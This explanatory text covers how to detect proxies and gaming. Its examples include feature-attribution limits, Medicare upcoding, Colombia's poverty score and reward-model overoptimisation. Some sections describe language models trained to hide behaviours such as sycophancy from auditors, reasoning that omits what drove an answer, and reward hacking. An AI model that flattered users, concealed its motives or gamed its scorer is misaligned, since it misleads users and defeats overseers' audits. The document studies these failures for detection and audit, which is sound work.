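When the suspected proxy is an input, researchers can test explanations on models with a known fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did this with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They added an irrelevant signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to all the training images of one class. For example, they put a hospital tag on the hand X-rays of children before puberty.

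To test whether a model relied on a signal, the researchers added the signal to images that the model had put in other classes. They called a model "spurious" if this moved more than 85 percent of the images into the class associated with the signal, and "normal" if it moved less than 10 percent.

They then computed attribution maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute to the prediction. They compared these maps using a similarity index, where values of 0.2 to 0.4 indicate weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high. The table gives the results of four attribution methods for the tag on hand X-rays.

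| Measure | Maps compared | A high value means | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | The spurious model's map of a tagged image, and a map that highlights only the tag | The method finds a signal that the investigator is looking for | 0.65 to 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | The two models' maps of an untagged image | An investigator without tagged images would see nothing unusual | 0.35 to 0.75 |
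| False alarm | The two models' maps of a tagged image | The method can make a sound model look faulty | 0.51 to 0.68 |

The methods found the tag fairly well on tagged images, but they also highlighted it for the normal model, which ignored the tag. The normal model's maps had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to a map that highlights only the tag. Guided backpropagation was the best method at finding the tag, but it also had the highest false-alarm value. A bright patch over a tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed reliance on the blurred background.

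The results for unknown signals are harder to interpret. For three of the four methods, the cause-for-concern values were only 0.35 to 0.39, so the two models' maps of untagged images differed. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the methods don't reveal an unknown tag. A difference between maps is of little use to an investigator who has only the suspect model and doesn't know what a sound model's maps would look like. Two sound models trained separately could also produce different maps.

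An investigator who doesn't suspect the tag may never look at an image that has it. If one image in 200 has the tag and the investigator examines the maps of 50 random images, there is a 78 percent chance that none of them is tagged. Once investigators suspect the tag, they can search for tagged images or make some.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested concept activation, a method in which the investigator names a concept, such as "hospital tag", and measures how strongly predictions depend on it. It detected reliance on the tag and the stripes with fewer false alarms than the attribution maps, but only when the researchers tested for those concepts by name. It also performed poorly on the blur.

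Finally, they asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw an attribution map, concept scores or the training images that had most influenced the prediction. The researchers warned one of two groups about possible irrelevant signals. The table gives the median ratings.

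| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Attribution map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people who had not been warned more cautious about the spurious model, but their rating of 3 did not amount to rejecting it. Only the group with both a warning and concept scores rejected it.

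*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown signals. Like Adebayo and colleagues, it evaluates explanations by comparing those from spurious models with those from non-spurious models. This comparison can show that an explanation contains information about a signal, but an investigator with only one suspect model would still need a way to recognise that information. Both papers study planted signals, so neither measures how often explanations reveal faults that arise in ordinary training.

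### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large class of attribution methods can fail even when the investigator knows which feature to check. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction in the reference data.
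- Linearity: if a model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function, its value and its reference data.

Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties. Integrated gradients add up the model's response to small changes along a path from a reference case to the case being explained.

Four simple models show what goes wrong. Each predicts a borrower's chance of repayment from savings alone. The applicant has $5,000, and half the people in the reference data have $1,000 and half have $9,000. The attribution to savings is each model's prediction at $5,000 minus the average of its predictions at $1,000 and $9,000.

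| Model | $1,000 | $4,000 | $5,000 | $6,000 | $9,000 | Attribution | Effect of saving a little more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 55% | 60% | 65% | 60% | +10 points | Raises the prediction |
| B | 40% | 65% | 60% | 55% | 60% | +10 points | Lowers it |
| C | 40% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | +10 points | None |
| D | 50% | 55% | 60% | 65% | 70% | 0 | Raises it |

Models A, B and C give savings the same attribution, but a small change in savings moves their outputs in opposite directions or not at all. Model D responds as strongly as A, yet its attribution is zero. The attribution depends on each model's output at $1,000 and $9,000, which can have little to do with how the model responds near $5,000.

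The theorem concerns an investigator who wants to tell two kinds of local behaviour apart, such as a model that responds to savings near this applicant and one that doesn't. The investigator may use any rule, provided it relies only on the attribution. Sensitivity is the lowest chance that the rule raises an alarm for a model that does respond, and specificity is the lowest chance that it stays silent for a model that doesn't. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

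specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

If a rule is guaranteed to catch at least 80 percent of responsive models, it also raises a false alarm at least 80 percent of the time for at least one unresponsive model. Raising an alarm at random 80 percent of the time, without looking at the model, would do as well.

The proof generalises the table. For any behaviour near the applicant, and any attribution, it constructs a model that has both. Two models with opposite behaviour can then have the same attribution, and a rule that uses nothing else must treat them alike. This requires two conditions:

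- Some of the reference data must lie outside the range around the applicant that the investigator is asking about.
- The set of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line segments outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this condition.

The theorem doesn't apply if the investigator knows the model is linear, because the attribution then gives the right direction. It also concerns the worst case, so it doesn't establish how often attributions mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore examined a family of very simple formulas with one randomly chosen coefficient. For a small change, the sign of the attribution gave the wrong direction between 25 and 50 percent of the time.

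They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and asked whether raising a given feature would raise the prediction, and whether the prediction was unusually sensitive to that feature. They found the right answers by changing the feature in small steps and recording the output. Shapley values and integrated gradients did little better than random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that look only at the model's behaviour near the input being explained did much better on some tabular datasets, but on images every method was near random guessing.

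These results matter because researchers do read attributions in the way that the theorem shows is unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues quote an analysis of cancer trials in which researchers took near-zero Shapley values to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. They may have been right, but their conclusion doesn't follow from the attribution, as model D shows.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose income and savings usually rise together, and two equally accurate models exist, one relying more on income and the other more on savings. A ranking that is faithful to each model will change if retraining replaces one with the other. A ranking that stays the same is wrong for one of them, and a tie leaves the order incomplete. This limit affects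 proxy detection because a good proxy is correlated with what it stands for. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs more models with misleading Shapley-based scores. It adds that SHAP, the popular software for calculating these scores, only approximates Shapley values, which makes the problem worse.

### Changing the input directly

Bilodeau and colleagues also describe a test that their theorem does not cover. The investigator changes the feature to each of n random values within a range of width δ, runs the model each time, and raises an alarm if any output differs from the original. A model that ignores the feature never triggers an alarm.

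The chance of catching a model that does respond depends on how suddenly its output can change. Let L be the steepest possible change in output per unit of the feature, and ε the smallest response that the investigator wants to detect. In the worst case, the response is confined to a stretch of width ε/L at one end of the range, and the chance of catching it is

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

Suppose a lender wants to know whether up to $5,000 of additional savings could change a prediction by 5 percentage points, and the model's output changes by at most 10 points per $1,000. Then ε/(Lδ) is 5/(10 × 5), or 0.1. If such a change is possible, testing twenty random values detects it at least 88 percent of the time, and testing thirty detects it 96 percent of the time.

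Bilodeau and colleagues use 2ε instead of ε, which would give 99 percent for twenty values. Their version is correct if the response peaks well inside the range, because values on either side of the peak can then reveal it. If the response peaks at an end of the range, only values on one side can. An investigator can guard against this by always testing the two end points as well.

The test requires many more runs of the model when several features have to change together. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of an investigator looking for a 1 percent change in output when the ten pixels of a watermark change by up to 5 percent. By their formula, about 20,000 runs give roughly a 90 percent chance of success. If the response peaks where all ten pixels are at the end of their range, the number rises to about 22 million. Testing a specific suspicion takes far fewer runs, since the investigator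 can add or remove the whole watermark.

The investigator also needs a realistic value for L. If a model is made of yes-or-no rules, its output can jump at a cut-off, so no finite L exists and testing random values could miss a very narrow response. For such a model, the investigator should test just above and below each cut-off.

Counterfactual explanations are limited because each describes a single change that would have reversed a decision, such as "with $2,000 more in savings, you would have been approved". *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves that if the model could be any continuous function, such an explanation doesn't help anyone predict its other outputs unless it comes with a guarantee of stability. Knowing that even higher savings would also lead to approval is not sufficient, because an applicant who saves the $2,000 but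 also changes jobs could still be refused.

### Language models and their written reasoning

Language models can also rely on a proxy. For example, a model that should give correct answers may instead agree with the user, because agreement tends to win approval. *AuditBench* (2026) tests whether auditors can find such behaviour. It uses 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users or opposing AI regulation, and not to admit the behaviour when asked directly.

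The auditor was an AI system that chose and used tools without human help. White-box tools examined the internal calculations of the model under investigation, while black-box tools used only its inputs and outputs. White-box tools sometimes helped, but the auditor did best with black-box ones. The most effective tools used other language models to write many different prompts for the model.

This is consistent with the results for images and tables, where changing the input was more informative than explaining a single output. Varying the prompts matters because the auditor doesn't know what triggers the behaviour. If 1 percent of possible prompts trigger it, 300 independently chosen prompts have a 95 percent chance of producing it at least once, while 300 versions of the same question may never produce it.

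The success rate also depended on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Models that learned it from artificial documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from examples of the behaviour, and stronger training against confessing made audits harder. An auditor who finds nothing therefore can't treat the success rate from one set of planted behaviours as the chance that the audit would have found a real one.

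Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an auditor can search this text for signs of gaming. A plan to satisfy the scorer without doing the task is a good reason to investigate. But the written reasoning can leave out something that affected the answer, or mention something that didn't.

An auditor can measure how often a model's written reasoning omits an influence on its answers. Suppose a model answers 1,000 factual questions, first on their own and then with a user's mistaken opinion added. In the second round, 200 answers change to match the opinion. Asking the questions again without the opinion produces only 20 such changes by chance, so the opinion probably caused about 180. If the written reasoning mentions the opinion in 60 of the 200 cases, someone who read only the reasoning would miss the other 140. The auditor should repeat this for each suspected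 influence, because a model may mention users' opinions more often than clues about how a test will be scored.

Developers can also make the reasoning less informative by accident. If they penalise a model during training for stating in its reasoning that it will flatter the user, it may learn to flatter without saying so. The absence of suspicious reasoning would then itself be a gamed measure. People can also deliberately build or adjust a model to give misleading explanations.

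### Testing a suspected proxy

An investigator can use explanations to list possible proxies and then test each one in four steps. For example, a hospital might suspect that its arthritis model relies on a tag that one clinic puts on its knee X-rays.

1. **State the suspicion.** The investigator writes down which input is the proxy, which way it should move the prediction and how large a response would matter. Here the claim is that the tag makes a diagnosis of arthritis more likely, and the hospital decides that a change in 5 percent of diagnoses would matter. Deciding this beforehand prevents the investigator from testing 50 inputs and reporting only the one that happened to stand out.
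2. **Alter the proxy alone.** The investigator copies 500 X-rays that the model classified as healthy and adds the tag to each. Because any change to an image might affect the model, a second set of copies gets a meaningless mark of the same size. With tabular data, the investigator must also update any feature calculated from the altered one, such as total assets when savings change, and avoid impossible cases, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years in the same job.
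3. **Measure the response.** Suppose the tag changes 60 of the 500 diagnoses to arthritis and the meaningless mark changes 5. The tag itself then accounts for about 55, or 11 percent. A result near zero would not fully clear the model, because two proxies can back each other up. If the model responds to either the tag or the type of scanner, removing only the tag from X-rays that have both changes nothing. The investigator should therefore also alter likely combinations.
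4. **Confirm on an independent measure.** Reliance on an input doesn't prove that it does harm, since patients at the clinic may really have more arthritis. Specialists who can't see the tag or the model's output could examine a random sample of patients. If 45 percent of untagged patients with a given score have arthritis but only 30 percent of tagged patients with the same score do, the model gives the tag too much weight.

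For a proxy label, the investigator has to change the second step, because the model never receives the label as an input. They can train another model on the same records with a different label, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, and compare the people each model selects. They can then use the independent measure to check which group has the greater need.

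## Detecting gaming by the people and organisations being scored

A model that relies on a proxy gives the people it scores a reason to change the proxy. Feature attributions can't show whether people are doing this, because faked and real changes produce the same attributions. An investigator has to study people's behaviour instead, and estimate what they would have reported if nothing had depended on their answers.

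### When gaming pays

Strategic classification treats each person or organisation being scored, called an agent, as weighing the benefit of a better score against the cost of getting it. In the standard version, which *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) sets out and criticises, an agent with features x switches to the features x′ that maximise

payout for x′ − cost of changing x to x′.

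Suppose a loan is worth $300 to each applicant, the lender approves scores of 600 or more, and raising a score costs $10 a point. Everyone from 571 to 599 pays to reach exactly 600, and nobody below 570 does. Scores therefore pile up at the cut-off and thin out just below it, a pattern researchers call bunching.

The standard version assumes that agents know the rule perfectly and respond to it optimally. Real people often have to guess, and some change their features in the wrong direction. People may therefore be trying to game the score even when scores don't cluster at the cut-off.

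### Gaming and real improvement

Changing a feature is a real improvement if it also changes the outcome, and gaming if it doesn't. Suppose a life insurer predicts heart disease from blood pressure and gym membership. A customer who joins a gym for the discount and never goes has gamed the model, because membership alone doesn't protect the heart, whereas one who lowers their high blood pressure has improved, because it helps cause heart disease. The insurer can look for gaming in later claims. If the new gym members have more heart attacks than the model predicts for them, while the customers with lower blood pressure have about as many as predicted, the problem is in the membership feature.

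Formal models of gaming often leave out real improvement. In *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (2024), for example, an agent's features can change but the true label stays fixed. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) lets agents manipulate, improve or do nothing. When improvement is moderately hard, agents far from the cut-off don't find it worthwhile. When it is very hard, every agent who acts at all manipulates. An investigator should therefore expect more gaming where real improvement is hard.

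*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) notes that if a qualified agent manipulates their features to get a positive decision, the decision is still correct. For example, a reliable borrower with a short credit history might open a second credit line just to improve their score, and then repay the loan they are given. Evidence that people altered a feature therefore doesn't show that the model misjudged them.

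### Why outlier detection fails

Fraud investigators often search for outliers, cases that differ sharply from the rest, but this fails when gaming is common. Suppose 20 health insurers cover similar patients, 10 percent of whom have diabetes. If 15 of the insurers report a rate of 15 percent, the five that honestly report 10 percent look unusual.

Outlier detection also fails when gaming is small. An insurer that exaggerates its diabetes rate from 10 to 12 percent doesn't stand out if honest insurers with different patients report anything from 8 to 14 percent. Individual records don't help much either, because a false diagnosis can look just like a real one.

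### The deterrence parameter

*Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2024) develops an alternative for this kind of case. The US government pays private health insurers more for patients with more reported diagnoses. Some insurers report extra diagnoses to raise their payments, an illegal practice called upcoding. According to figures the paper cites, upcoding costs taxpayers more than $12 billion a year, while the government spent about $100 million on audits in 2023. The government therefore needs to choose which insurers to audit, and it has no list of known offenders to train a model on.

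In their framework, an insurer whose patients have a true diagnosis rate of d* reports the rate d that maximises

R(d) − λ × c(d − d*),

where R is the payout and c is the cost of exaggerating. The gaming deterrence parameter, λ, measures how heavily that cost weighs on the insurer. A low λ means that the insurer is more willing to game.

Chang and colleagues give an example in which the payout equals the reported rate, d, and the cost is λ times the square of the exaggeration. Insurer 1 has a λ of 10 and a true rate of 5 percent. An honest report earns it 0.05. A report of 10 percent earns 0.10 − 10 × 0.05² = 0.075, and a report of 15 percent earns 0.05 again. In general, the best exaggeration is 1/(2λ), which is 5 percentage points for Insurer 1 and 1.7 points for Insurer 2.

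| | Insurer 1 | Insurer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence parameter λ | 10 | 30 |
| True diagnosis rate | 5% | 12% |
| Reported rate | 10% | 13.7% |
| Lowest λ consistent with the report | 5 | 3.66 |

The government sees only the reported rates. Insurer 1's reported rate of 10 percent is consistent with a λ of 5 if none of its patients has the disease, 10 if the true rate is 5 percent, and 50 if it is 9 percent. As the true rate approaches 10 percent, λ grows without limit. The government can therefore establish only a lower bound on λ from the report, which in this example is 1/(2 × reported rate), or 5.

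Ranking insurers by this bound gives the wrong order. Insurer 2 has the lower bound, 3.66 against 5, so it looks more willing to game, although it exaggerates only a third as much. The bound falls as the reported rate rises, so this ranking puts the insurers with the highest reported rates first and would penalise an honest insurer for covering sicker people.

### Ranking by a causal comparison

The order becomes clear if both insurers report on the same patients. With Insurer 1's patients, Insurer 2 would report 6.7 percent instead of 10. With Insurer 2's patients, Insurer 1 would report 17 percent instead of 13.7. Insurer 1 reports the higher rate in both comparisons. Under their assumptions, Chang and colleagues prove that the agent that would report the higher rate for the same population always has the lower λ. An investigator can therefore rank the agents by λ without knowing its values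 or the true rates.

The investigator compares similar patients because nobody can swap the insurers' patients. Suppose each insurer covers both younger and older people and exaggerates by the same number of points in both groups.

| | Insurer 1 | Insurer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients who are older | 20% | 80% |
| Reported rate, younger patients | 7.7% | 4.3% |
| Reported rate, older patients | 19.3% | 16.0% |
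| Reported rate, all patients | 10.0% | 13.7% |

Insurer 2 has the higher overall rate only because its patients are older. Within each age group, Insurer 1 reports 3.3 points more.

With many insurers and patient characteristics, the investigator can train a model to predict whether an insurer will report a diagnosis for a given patient. For each pair of insurers, they enter the same patients into the model under both names, average the difference in predicted diagnoses, and use the results to sort the insurers. If every estimated difference is within 1 percentage point of the truth, two insurers can be in the wrong order only if their true difference is 1 point or less.

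The method depends on several assumptions:

- All the insurers face the same payout formula, and the same cost function apart from λ.
- Exaggerating always raises the payout, but its cost grows faster as the exaggeration gets larger.
- The recorded patient characteristics are true, and no unrecorded difference between the insurers' patients affects their diagnoses. This is conditional exchangeability again.
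- Every kind of patient has some chance of being with each insurer, which is positivity.
- Any difference that remains between reports on similar patients is due to gaming.

An insurer that tests patients more thoroughly would break the last assumption, since it would find more real cases of diabetes and appear to be gaming the most. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that investigators can't verify conditional exchangeability statistically, or check that agents maximise payout minus cost.

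A ranking also only compares insurers with each other. It always puts one first, even if all of them are honest, and it can't reveal gaming that all insurers do to the same extent.

### Simulated insurers and real Medicare records

Chang and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data, with 20 agents and 500 cases per agent. They varied how much the agents' populations differed. When the populations differed most, the agents most willing to game had the healthiest patients, so their reported rates looked modest.

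When the populations differed almost as much as the simulation allowed, seven audits guided by the best causal method found 86 percent of the five worst offenders on average. Seven audits guided by an outlier detector found 52 percent, and seven random audits would find 35 percent. At the largest difference, the share found, averaged over every possible number of audits, was 84 percent for the causal method and 47 percent for random choice. Auditing the agents with the highest reported rates did worse than random choice, at 30 percent.

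The advantage disappeared when all the agents had similar populations. The same causal method then averaged 61 percent and the outlier detector 65 percent, a difference well within the variation between runs. Two other causal methods did better in that setting, at 73 and 76 percent, but were worse than the first when populations differed most. Because the researchers generated the data to satisfy the method's assumptions, these results don't show how well it works when the assumptions fail.

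The second test used records from Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. Records from private insurers aren't widely available, so Chang and colleagues studied diagnoses by doctors and hospitals and treated each state as one agent. Using data on 37,893 patients, they ranked the states by how often patients were diagnosed with uncomplicated diabetes in 2019, adjusting for age, sex, race and diagnoses in 2018. No true ranking exists, so they checked theirs against 104 statistics about each state's health care. Four of the five strongest positive correlations involved for-profit providers, which researchers have long suspected of upcoding more than others.

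| State statistic | Correlation with the gaming ranking | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| For-profit share of outpatient physical and speech therapy providers | 0.294 | 0.036 |
| Number of for-profit hospitals for each non-profit one | 0.272 | 0.053 |
| For-profit hospices as a share of providers | 0.232 | 0.101 |
| Outpatient surgery centres as a share of providers | 0.222 | 0.118 |
| For-profit hospitals as a share of providers | 0.222 | 0.118 |

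This is weak confirmation. If none of the 104 statistics were related to the ranking, about five would still have p-values below 0.05 by chance, and about half of those correlations would be positive. Only one positive correlation had a p-value below 0.05. The ranking is also imprecise, because the sample contains an average of about 740 patients per state. If 10 percent of a state's patients have the diagnosis, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points in a state with a sample of that size, and it is wider in small states.

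Even a strong correlation would have other explanations. For-profit providers might be more common in states where more people have undiagnosed diabetes, or where doctors test for it more often. Chang and colleagues say that differences in the quality of care could explain the results. The adjustment for earlier diagnoses could also hide gaming. If a state's doctors already exaggerated diagnoses in 2018, their patients would look sicker in the records, and a high rate in 2019 would seem justified.

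### A poverty score in Colombia

When a decision depends on a cut-off, the scores can provide much stronger evidence of gaming. Colombia's Census of the Poor gave families a score from 0 (poorest) to 100, based on interviews about their housing, education, income and possessions. Urban families with scores of 47 or below qualified for subsidised health insurance. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examined records for about 18 million people from 1994 to 2003.

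Some time after July 1997, the central government gave municipal officials the formula for the score. From 1998, the records show a sudden drop in the number of people just above a score of 47, and the drop grew until 2003. Camacho and Conover checked several innocent explanations. They calculated the same score from household surveys in 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had anything to gain from a low score, and found no such drop, so a change in the economy is an unlikely cause. They also found that interviewers had not shifted towards poorer neighbourhoods.

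To find out how the manipulation worked, the researchers recalculated the scores from the recorded answers. Most matched the recorded scores, so most of the manipulation involved giving or entering false answers instead of overwriting the final score. They then searched for families in the same municipality and month with almost identical answers, and found about 415,000 people with suspicious records. Of these, 97 percent scored below the threshold, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 survey. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same supervisor and data-entry clerk.

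A test for bunching would not have found those 45,000 records, because 31 is far below 47. Investigators should therefore also look for repeated answers and impossible values, such as the whole-number scores, found in four municipalities, that the formula could not have produced.

The evidence suggests that the gaming was mainly by officials rather than families. Local politicians could win votes by making more people eligible, and the jump at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were closer. Before officials had the formula, many people believed that an interview was enough to qualify, and the number of interviews rose sharply before elections. Both the people a score describes and the people who record it can therefore game it.

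Bunching also undermines the regression-discontinuity designs described earlier. If officials moved well-connected families from 49 to 46, the people on the two sides of the cut-off were no longer alike, and comparing their health would not measure the effect of the insurance.

### Measuring the cost of gaming in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, cite an estimate that the manipulation in Colombia amounted to 7 percent of the national health and social security budget. To predict which features people would game, they measured the cost of changing each one. They recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi to install an app that recorded how they used their phones, as digital lenders' apps do in Kenya. In some weeks the app offered a randomly chosen reward for one behaviour, such as 3 shillings for every text sent.

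For each extra US cent of reward per action, participants sent about 25 more texts a week, but called only 0.5 more people during working hours. Texts were easier to manipulate than calls, and outgoing messages and calls were easier to manipulate than incoming ones. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation 2.5 times as easy as someone at the 10th.

The researchers then offered up to 1,000 shillings to participants whom the app classified as high earners. A standard model, trained on ordinary phone use, added 0.625 cents to the payment for each outgoing call and subtracted 0.395 cents for each outgoing text. The cost estimates imply that a participant who knew these weights would make about one more call and send 11 fewer texts a week. Texts are therefore the feature to verify first, even though the model gives each one less weight than a call.

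Participants who didn't know the formula tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, the opposite of what the model rewarded. Those who saw the formula moved in the rewarded direction. Neither response was clearly distinguishable from chance, but payments were less accurate when participants could see the formula. Across three targets (income, intelligence and phone activity), the typical error in payments was $4.00 when the standard formula was secret and $4.93 when it was disclosed, an increase of 23 percent. A model that gave less weight to easily manipulated features had an error of $4.31 when disclosed, 8 percent above that of the secret standard model.

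Phone use explained only about 2 percent of the differences in income, so these percentages may not carry over to a model that predicts well. They also come from the 2020 version of the paper, since retitled *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026).

Many companies keep their formula secret and retrain the model when people learn to game it. In a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, the weight on the most easily manipulated feature fell from 3.04 to almost zero after one retraining on gamed data. When each retraining used only the latest data, the weight kept alternating between high and low. If a feature loses its weight after retraining, the owner should check whether people are gaming it, although external drift could also be the cause.

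### From a suspicious pattern to an audit

An investigator can start with the easiest test, looking for scores bunched just inside a threshold. Suppose 1,000 families score within one point of the threshold, with 560 on the eligible side and 440 on the other. A smooth distribution would put about 500 on each side, and a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 5,000 samples. But if 60 families gamed their scores to become eligible, the other 500 on that side are honest, so accusing everyone just inside the threshold would be wrong about nine times in ten. Bunching can also reflect real changes in behaviour, for example if people work fewer hours to keep their income below a benefit limit.

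The investigator can strengthen or weaken the case by comparing scores before and after people learned the formula, and doing the same for a group with nothing to gain. Suppose the share of a lender's applicants with a second credit line rises from 20 to 30 percent after the formula leaks, while the share in an anonymous survey of similar people rises from 20 to 23 percent. The leak may then account for 7 points of the increase. Some of those applicants may have reported an existing account for the first time after learning it would count, and others may have really improved their finances. If the formula is still secret, the owner can disclose it to a random half of applicants, as the Kenyan researchers did with their participants, so that outside events affect both halves equally.

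Neither comparison shows which features are false, so the next step is to verify them in a random sample of cases. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study by Banerjee and others in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led households to underreport owning one by 16 percent in a later survey, which a home visit could reveal. The sample must be random because an audit of suspicious cases alone can't show how common gaming is. It should also include cases without the rewarded feature, because honest mistakes go in both directions. Suppose auditors check 400 cases and find 40 errors in the applicant's favour and 10 against. If honest mistakes are equally likely to go either way, they would explain about 10 of the 40, leaving about 30 unexplained.

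Auditors make mistakes, and people with few documents may be unable to prove a true claim. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants gamed a feature, and an audit catches them all but also wrongly flags 3 percent of the honest applicants. About 28 of the 78 people flagged would be honest, which is more than a third. Applicants therefore need a chance to respond before they lose anything.

If organisations such as insurers or municipalities supply the scores, the investigator can use the causal comparison to decide which to audit more closely. Even in the simulation, where all the assumptions held, an average of 2.7 of the seven agents audited were not among the five worst. In practice, the method could also flag a hospital that treats unusually sick patients or diagnoses them more carefully. Chang and colleagues warn that powerful organisations could use accusations of gaming against people less able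 to defend themselves. They suggest first running the method alongside existing audits, letting people see its results but not act on them.

The random audit provides the independent measure needed to judge that trial. If auditors find unsupported diagnoses in 12 percent of records from the highest-ranked insurers and 4 percent of records from a random sample of all insurers, the ranking is helping them find gaming. If the figures are 5 and 4 percent, the ranking mostly reflects differences other than gaming.

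## Detecting gaming by the system itself

A machine-learning system can game its own score without anyone intending it, unlike insurers and officials, who game scores for their own gain. This happens because training and selection favour any behaviour that raises the score, including behaviour that exploits the scorer's mistakes. Researchers call this reward hacking, or overoptimisation when it develops gradually during training.

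### How optimisation finds the gap

Suppose a chatbot drafts 100 answers to each question and shows the one with the highest score. The score comes from a reward model, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. If the reward model scores long answers slightly too high, the chosen draft will usually be better than average but also longer than it should be.

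Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case, in which the score is true quality plus independent noise and both are normally distributed:

expected gain in quality = gain in score × V / (V + N).

V is the variance of quality and N is the variance of the noise. If the two are equal, an answer that scores 2 points above average is expected to be only 1 point above average in quality. Higher-scoring answers are still better on average, so noise of this kind can't make quality fall.

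Quality can fall when optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. Suppose the answers in its training data were all 300 words or shorter, and the longer ones were more informative. The reward model may then still assign higher scores to longer answers at 1,000 words, where the extra text is padding. Optimising harder for high scores produces more such answers.

### The overoptimisation curve

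Gao and colleagues measured how this gap grows. Human judgements of every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model as the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on most of those labels. They then optimised language models against a proxy and recorded the gold score as well. When the system picked the best of n drafts, they found that

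true score = d × (α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy, and d measures how far the system has moved from the starting model. More exactly, d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For the best of n drafts, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The table uses α = 1 and β = 0.2 and assumes for simplicity that the proxy score equals d.

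| Distance d | Drafts to choose from | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 150 | 2 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 3 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 24 million | 4 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 200 billion | 5 | 0 |

The true score peaks at a distance of 2.5 and returns to its starting value at 5, while the proxy keeps rising. But the last two rows go far beyond the evidence. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 drafts, then tested it on up to 60,000, a distance of about 3.2.

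Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's parameters to earn higher scores, follows a different curve, d × (α − β ln d). It moves the model much further for the same improvement, so an owner can't use the same distance limit for both methods. Proxies with more parameters or more training data allowed more optimisation before the true score fell. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

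### Finding where the two scores part

The owner of a system usually doesn't know α or β, but can detect overoptimisation without them. On the curve for drafts, the true score changes at a rate of α − 2βd as d increases. This rate shrinks steadily and reaches zero at d = α/(2β). Because the proxy rises throughout, the owner can score successive versions of the model on both the proxy and an independent measure, and plot one against the other:

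- While both rise in a constant ratio, the improvement is probably real.
- When the independent measure starts to rise more slowly, part of the proxy's gain may be gaming, although the model may also be running out of real improvements to make.
- When the independent measure falls, further optimisation is making the model worse, and the owner should go back to an earlier version.

Suppose the owner grades each version's answers to the same 400 questions, and the per-question differences between two versions' grades have a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of the average difference is then 0.05. In the table, the drop from 1.25 to 1.20 is one standard error and could easily be chance, while the drop from 1.25 to 0.80 is nine standard errors. The owner will therefore tend to notice the peak only after passing it, but a short delay does little harm because the curve is almost flat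 around the peak.

### What researchers have found since 2022

A system can overoptimise without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimisation curve seen in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

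How far an owner can usefully optimise depends on how much preference data the proxy learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the gain in true quality is at most

σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM)),

where σ is the standard deviation of quality among answers, K is the permitted divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation can't raise the limit and risks gaming the proxy. More data raises it only slowly. If p is 0.01, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the limit from 3.3σ to 3.9σ.

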